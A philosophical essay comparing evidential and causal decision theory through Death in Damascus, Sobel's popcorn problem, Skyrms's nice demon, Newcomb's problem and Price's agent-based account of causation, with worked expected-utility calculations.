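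Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written in his appointment book the city where he predicts she will be, and his predictions are very reliable. She dies only if she is in that city. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
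| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

An evidentialist who doesn't deliberate further stays, since Death will probably find her either way and staying saves the cost of the journey. If he is 99% accurate, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9. As a causalist leans toward staying, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, and the reverse happens as she leans toward fleeing. Neither act is therefore ratifiable. Skyrms pointed out that in a similar case, with a "mean demon", nobody could have the strong self-knowledge he described, because it requires a ratifiable act.

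Gibbard and Harper accepted the instability. Later causalists, including James Joyce, have the agent deliberate until the two acts have equal expected utility, and then use a chance device to choose. Khan puts the resulting probability of fleeing at 0.474, assuming Death is 99% accurate. (I get about 0.449 with her payoffs, but the difference doesn't affect her argument.) She asks whether Huttegger's evidentialist would reach the same probability.

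Let s be Tereza's probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. Then

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f.

Fleeing is better if s + f is less than 0.9, and staying is better if the sum is greater. Huttegger's model requires s and f to approach each other but doesn't specify how. Khan thinks it most plausible that they take the shortest path, moving by equal amounts until they meet at their average. Both values reflect Death's skill as a predictor, so Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. If they do move by equal amounts, their sum never changes, so her starting beliefs decide whether she flees or stays.

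| Chance of Death in Aleppo if she stays (s) | Chance of Death in Aleppo if she flees (f) | Sum | Where both end | Tereza's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.00 | 50% | stays |
| 5% | 90% | 0.95 | 47.5% | stays |
| 5% | 80% | 0.85 | 42.5% | flees |

In every row Tereza initially thinks Death is a good predictor, and a modest change in her estimate of his skill reverses the outcome. If the sum is exactly 0.9, the acts remain tied and her choice probability doesn't change.

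Other paths also show that the result depends on how Tereza deliberates. Suppose she starts from the first row. If only s changes, rising to 99%, she becomes almost sure that Death is in Aleppo, so she stays. If only f changes, falling to 1%, she becomes almost sure that he is in Damascus, so she flees. She would end at the causalist's 0.474 only if s and f both reached 45% at the moment when her probability of fleeing was 0.474. Khan reasonably regards an agreement that needs such exact timing as forced.

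Newcomb's problem lacks this sensitivity because the recommendation there depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, whereas in Death in Damascus it depends on their sum. Khan shows that if the opaque box holds either a larger prize a or a smaller prize b, and the transparent box holds c, the acts tie when the difference is c/(a − b). This value is 0.001 with the usual prizes, and it is positive whenever the transparent box contains anything. A difference that shrinks to zero must therefore fall below it, whatever path the two probabilities take, but there is no such guarantee for their sum in Death in Damascus.

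Khan concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories. I think this needs qualifying because the agents she compares end up with different beliefs. Joyce's causalist still considers Death 99% accurate when she reaches for her chance device, while Huttegger's evidentialist no longer treats her act as evidence of where Death is. A causalist who shared that belief would use the same probabilities as the evidentialist and make the same choice.

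The causalist's probabilities may also be closer to the evidentialist's than they seem. Fusco (2025), in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, considers versions of CDT that use the probability that a state would result if the agent performed an act. She argues that this probability collapses into the evidential one when we take into account what the agent would believe after learning that she had performed the act. Fusco's argument concerns how the causalist's beliefs respond to her act, and it doesn't support Huttegger's assumption that deliberation makes the act uninformative before the agent performs it.

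Death in Damascus also makes that assumption look stranger than it did in Newcomb's problem. In the first row of the table, Tereza ends up certain that she will stay, yet she gives even odds that Death went to the wrong city. She began by thinking him almost infallible, and she has since only thought about her own beliefs and desires. The agent in Newcomb's problem may lose confidence in the predictor in the same way, but the loss is easier to overlook there because, once the gap has closed, her choice doesn't depend on what she believes about him.

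## Whether the two theories would agree, and whether one would be redundant

Eells's fourth premise is that EDT and CDT agree once the act and the state are independent for the agent. This guarantees agreement only between an evidentialist and a causalist who hold the same beliefs about the state when they choose. If deliberating as an evidentialist changes those beliefs, the agent may choose an act that a causalist who started with the same beliefs would reject. This matters when no act is dominant, as Khan found with Death in Damascus.

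### The popcorn problem

Sobel had already pressed this objection in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. In his example, a woman at the cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out, so she has decided to stay in her seat. She also believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, whenever there is popcorn and only then. She thinks she is highly suggestible, and is nearly sure she will go to the lobby only if the signal makes her.

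| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −1 | 0 |

With these illustrative payoffs, suppose she gives herself a 1% chance of going, and thinks popcorn is 99% likely if she goes and 1% likely if she stays. Under EDT, going is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 and staying is worth −0.01. CDT instead uses her overall probability of popcorn, which is only about 2%, so going is worth about −9.6 and staying about −0.02. Sobel thinks she should clearly stay, because she is nearly sure there is no popcorn to buy.

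Sobel grants Eells, for the sake of argument, that deliberation will eventually make the agent's act uninformative. The problem is that deliberation also makes her more confident that there is popcorn. EDT favors going, and since she expects to follow EDT, she becomes more confident that she will go. Going is a sign of popcorn, so her confidence that there is some also rises, and her next calculation favors going again. By the time her act provides no new evidence, she is nearly sure of finding popcorn, and EDT still recommends going.

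She doesn't have to become sure. Once the two conditional probabilities are equal, going is better if they are above 10/21, or about 48%. If they move toward each other by equal amounts, as Khan supposed in Tereza's case, they meet at 50% and EDT recommends going at every step.

In *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), Eells denied that this was a counterexample. A defender of his view can question how the woman reasons. She knows that her growing inclination to go comes from an EDT calculation. The signal played no part in it, so the inclination should not make her more confident that there is popcorn. She can also notice that she still believes the vendor has sold out, which suggests that nothing has influenced her. If she reasons this way, her probability of popcorn remains low and EDT recommends staying.

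Sobel mentions another version that avoids this reply, in which the manager is a very reliable predictor who wants to sell as much popcorn as possible and waste as little. He may have foreseen her calculation, so an inclination that comes from calculating is still evidence of popcorn. But in this version it is less clear that staying is right. An evidentialist who knows that the manager anticipates evidentialists has good reason to expect popcorn, and a causalist who became as confident of it would go to the lobby too.

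Jeffrey's test of ratifiability gives no better result in the original version. Suppose the woman has decided to go. If an accident stopped her, that would tell her nothing about the popcorn, so she would still expect to find some and going would still look best. Now suppose she has decided to stay. If she found herself on the way to the lobby anyway, that would be a sign that the signal had overridden her decision, so going looks best again. Going is therefore the only ratifiable act, although she began nearly sure that it was pointless.

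Sobel concluded that dominance is incidental to the dispute. In his view, a good test case needs only a plainly rational act that EDT rejects. He doubted that anyone would have tried the tickle defense if philosophers had noticed this when they recast Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two kinds of expected utility.

In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) argued that even ideal agents who followed the two theories would choose differently in some cases without a dominant act. He added that they would hope for different things in some cases about other people. Self-knowledge might not help in those cases. For example, a woman may hope that her friend won't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the gene, but she cannot inspect her friend's desires.

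### The Nice Demon

Skyrms proved that no coherent, continuous model of deliberation makes the two theories agree from every starting point. His proof also uses a case with no dominant act. The agent is certain that a "nice demon" has correctly predicted which of two acts she will choose, and the demon rewards her if he was right.

| | Demon predicted act 1 | Demon predicted act 2 |
|---|---|---|
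| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

She starts out 90% sure she will choose act 1 and 10% sure she will choose act 2. Under EDT, the acts are worth 1 and 2, because choosing either one would make her certain of its reward. Under CDT, they are worth 0.9 and 0.2, because she thinks the demon has probably prepared for act 1.

Skyrms first shows that if she is coherent, deliberation cannot weaken her trust in the demon. Being coherent here means that nobody can exploit her changing beliefs to guarantee that she loses money. She gives a wrong prediction zero probability, so she would give away a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong. If her probability of a mistake later rose to 5%, she would pay five cents to get the bet back, and would have lost five cents whatever the demon did. A coherent agent therefore never raises that probability above zero, and EDT's values stay at 1 and 2 for as long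 as she is undecided.

When she decides, she becomes certain of one act and, by continuity, of the matching prediction. CDT then values the acts at 1 and 0 if she has settled on act 1, and at 0 and 2 if she has settled on act 2. Neither pair matches EDT's values.

The theorem is about the values the theories assign to the acts, and the theories can still rank the acts the same way. If she settles on act 2, both theories rank it first and differ only over how bad act 1 would be. But a causalist who starts from the same beliefs will settle on act 1, which looks better to her from the outset and better still as she grows more confident of choosing it. If the demon is as reliable as they both think, the evidentialist wins 2 and the causalist wins 1. A defender of EDT might wonder why she should want the causalist's answer in this case.

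Skyrms allowed in a note that his argument may not be decisive. Eells's side could say that the special kind of rational agent they have in mind should not start with such beliefs. The proof depends on the agent being completely certain about the demon, and a cautious person would not be.

Ruling out certainty avoids the proof, but the two agents may still choose differently. If the demon is only 99% reliable, the agent can lose confidence in him without incoherence, and her conditional probabilities might converge on even odds. Act 1 would then be worth 0.5 and act 2 would be worth 1 under EDT, and also under CDT given those beliefs. But a causalist who starts out 90% sure of act 1 initially values the acts at about 0.89 and 0.22, so she still moves toward act 1.

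### The charge that CDT is superfluous

If EDT always gave the right answer to a rational agent, decision theorists could do without CDT. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) attributes this view to Eells and answers it by considering slips, in which an agent chooses one act but performs another. Self-knowledge can at best make the state independent of what the agent chooses, but EDT needs it to be independent of what she does. Eells therefore needs a further condition, which Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Given the state and the agent's attitudes, she must be as likely to choose an act and slip into its alternative as to choose the alternative and slip into the act.

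Armendt's counterexample is van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners can confess or stay silent. They get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years, so confessing is dominant. Suppose both have decided to confess, but one time in ten something makes them both do the opposite, and it never affects only one of them. Confessing then means four years and staying silent means one, so EDT favors silence even for a prisoner who knows his own mind completely.

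Eells and the philosopher Elliott Sober defended the condition about slips in 1986. They argued that if an agent thinks her act will match the state however she deliberates, she shouldn't regard her situation as one for rational decision. In milder cases, they held, the standards of rational choice apply to a lesser degree, and EDT fails only to the extent that they don't apply. Armendt doubts that these standards can apply in degrees. He replies that even if they can, EDT gives bad advice in problems where they apply to a considerable degree.

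An evidentialist has a simpler answer, which Ahmed gave to van Fraassen's smoking case. The prisoner controls only his decision, so EDT should rank decisions. If the other prisoner has decided to confess, deciding to confess brings an average of 3.7 years in prison and deciding to stay silent brings 9. If the other has decided to stay silent, deciding to confess brings 1 year and deciding to stay silent brings 1.3. Deciding to confess is better either way, and EDT recommends it as long as self-knowledge makes the two prisoners' decisions independent.

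This answer doesn't cover another of Armendt's cases, in which the influence comes before the decision. An otherwise rational agent believes that space aliens influence her choices in a random 1% of the problems she faces, and that she can't detect this beforehand. Armendt sees no reason to exclude her from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, 1% could be enough to make EDT favor one box. Suppose that she and the aliens are each equally likely to pick either option, and that the predictor foresees only the aliens' choices. The million is then one percentage point more likely if she takes one box than if she takes both, and EDT favors one box when this difference is more than 0.1 points.

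Eells also argued that CDT needs metatickles as much as EDT does. He and William Harper illustrated this with a choice among three acts, in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose one of them, C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast A or B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

CDT recommends B if the agent's probability that the predictor forecast C is below one third, C if it is between one third and one half, and A if it is higher. But only B is ratifiable. Someone who has settled on A should expect that the predictor did not forecast C, and would then prefer B. Someone who has settled on C would prefer A. Eells and Harper thought B was correct, so they faulted CDT for ever recommending A or C.

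Armendt thinks that an agent whose beliefs favor A should choose A. If she learns something by deliberating, she should use it, but CDT already covers how to do so. He also doubts that every plausible way of learning would lead her to B, and the payoffs support his doubt. Suppose she starts out 60% sure of choosing C and shifts gradually toward whichever act looks best. A looks best at first, so her probability of C falls. Below 50%, C looks best and the probability rises again. She settles at 50% each for A and C, where both are worth 3 and B is worth only 2.5. Self-observation alone therefore doesn't lead her to B, as Eells and Harper wanted.

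### Causal beliefs in the repaired theory

The opposite charge is that EDT, once repaired, is redundant. Skyrms makes this point about ratifiability. To define a ratifiable act precisely within Jeffrey's framework, he has to identify states that the agent's acts cannot influence. Anyone who can identify those states can calculate causal expected utility directly, which Skyrms considers the simplest way to find the right act.

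Eells's argument for trusting EDT also has premises about causes, but EDT itself can do without causal notions. A smoker who has noticed her urge could apply EDT to the population figures without any beliefs about what causes what. Eells needs causal beliefs to argue that something will always fill the same role as the urge.

This is harder to say of the models of deliberation. In Huttegger's model, a separate process closes the gap between the two conditional probabilities. If smoking does cause cancer, that gap must stay open, or the smoker would reason herself out of a well-founded fear. Someone has to decide where the process applies, and anyone who decides by asking what the act can influence already has the information that CDT uses. An evidentialist could reply that self-knowledge closes the gap only when it should close, since knowing your desires doesn't stop smoking from causing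 cancer. But Huttegger's model assumes that the gap closes, so it cannot show this.

### Price and the agent's viewpoint

Huw Price accepts that EDT and CDT have the same content and explains causal belief in terms of the viewpoint of someone deciding what to do. He counts his own 1986 and 1991 papers as versions of the tickle defense. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he says that the defense puts the emphasis in the wrong place.

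Price's later argument does not require the smoker to discover a particular desire. An observer can predict what she will do, but while she deliberates she has no such prediction to rely on, because it is up to her whether it comes true. Suppose she thinks her choice is correlated with something she could, in principle, find out beforehand. She could find it out and then do the opposite, which would break the correlation. Price concludes that a free agent cannot regard her act as evidence for such a thing. His argument applies to every choice from the start of deliberation, whereas the tickle defense requires finding a screening fact in each case.

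This conflicts with the models of Skyrms and Huttegger, in which the agent assigns a probability to each of her own acts. Huttegger notes that philosophers disagree about whether she can do this while she deliberates, and assumes that she can. He also describes his own reconciliation as more modest than the one based on the agent's viewpoint. He holds only that an act isn't evidence of the past for a person who acts with integrity, not that this is true for everyone who is deciding.

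Price then uses this viewpoint to explain causation. He proposes that a result depends causally on an act if an expert, judging from the agent's position, would treat the act as evidence for the result. Price and Liu ask whether a causal connection makes it rational to act for the sake of a result, or whether the rationality of doing so makes the connection causal. CDT, as philosophers usually understand it, assumes the first.

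Price models his account on Lewis's treatment of chance. Suppose a winning bet on a fair coin pays $100 for heads and $50 for tails, but a reliable crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when you bet. Based on the known chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25, but based on the crystal ball, they are worth $1 and $49.50. Lewis thought such evidence should override known chances, and Price asks why it shouldn't also override causal beliefs. If you may decline to bet, the crystal ball shows only what happens given one of your possible acts, which is the kind of evidence Lewis's CDT ignores. Lewis set such cases aside and said he had no firm views about them.

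To decide whether an act is evidence in the relevant sense, Price imagines assigning acts at random. People assigned by a coin toss to abstain from smoking would be no less likely to carry the gene, so the smoker should smoke. If Newcomb's predictor could foresee even random choices, people assigned to take one box would still get rich, so Price recommends taking one box. He would say that the million depends causally on the choice, but he lets causalists use "causal" differently if they admit that causation in their sense no longer guides rational choice in this case. A more realistic predictor would fail to foresee random choices, and Price would take both boxes when facing such a predictor.

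Price anticipates the complaint that he has merely changed the meaning of "causation". He answers by asking causalists why causal dependence, as they understand it, should guide choice. Causalists can reply that the contents of the box are already settled and taking both adds $1,000. Price then has to deny that someone who took one box would still have found the million if she had taken both.

Price's argument about breaking correlations also raises a problem for his verdict on the seer. If the agent could look into the opaque box before choosing, she could take both boxes when it was full and prove the seer wrong. By Price's reasoning, then, she can trust the seer completely only if she cannot learn the contents in advance. But in the usual story the money is already on the table, and nothing in principle prevents someone from checking.

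Other critics do not accept that strange evidence calls for a new account of causation. *Decision and foreknowledge* defends a version of CDT for which cases of knowledge about the future pose no new threat. *Egan and Agents* accepts that EDT can mislead an agent, and corrects the theory by replacing her conditional probabilities with fictitious equal ones. Price, by contrast, thinks that in the medical cases the agent's real conditional probabilities are already equal if she reasons properly.

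### Ahmed's two verdicts

Neither charge of redundancy applies to Ahmed, because he uses the tickle defense only for the medical cases and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. His case for taking one box draws on the "Why ain't you rich?" argument. People who take one box win far more on average than people who take both, and everyone can foresee this, so it seems perverse to call the poorer group rational.

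Causalists such as James Joyce reply that people who take one box and people who take both had different opportunities. Most people who take both boxes face an empty opaque box, and would have won nothing by taking it alone. Those who took only the opaque box and found the million would have won $1,000 more by taking both. The two groups' average winnings are also just EDT's expected values, so a causalist has no reason to accept them as a measure of good choice.

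Taken at face value, the argument would also count against smoking, since abstainers in the invented population do better on average than smokers. To recommend smoking, Ahmed has to compare people who share what the agent knows about herself. Smokers do better than abstainers both among people with the urge and among people without it.

An evidential decision theorist can apply the same standard to the smoking gene case and to Newcomb's problem, and still take one box, provided that the predictor remains accurate among people who share the agent's known beliefs and desires. The two verdicts are then consistent, because once the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, her choice gives her further evidence about the prediction but not about the gene. This requires the predictor to detect something about her choice that she cannot.

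A gene could in principle have the same hidden connection with her choice. If, among people with identical known desires, smokers were sufficiently more likely to carry it, EDT would recommend abstaining. Ahmed could reply, as Horwich did in a passage Price quotes, that such cases are as unrealistic as Newcomb's problem, so our intuitions about them carry no authority. But the smoker's reason for smoking, that abstaining cannot remove the gene, is the same as in the ordinary case.
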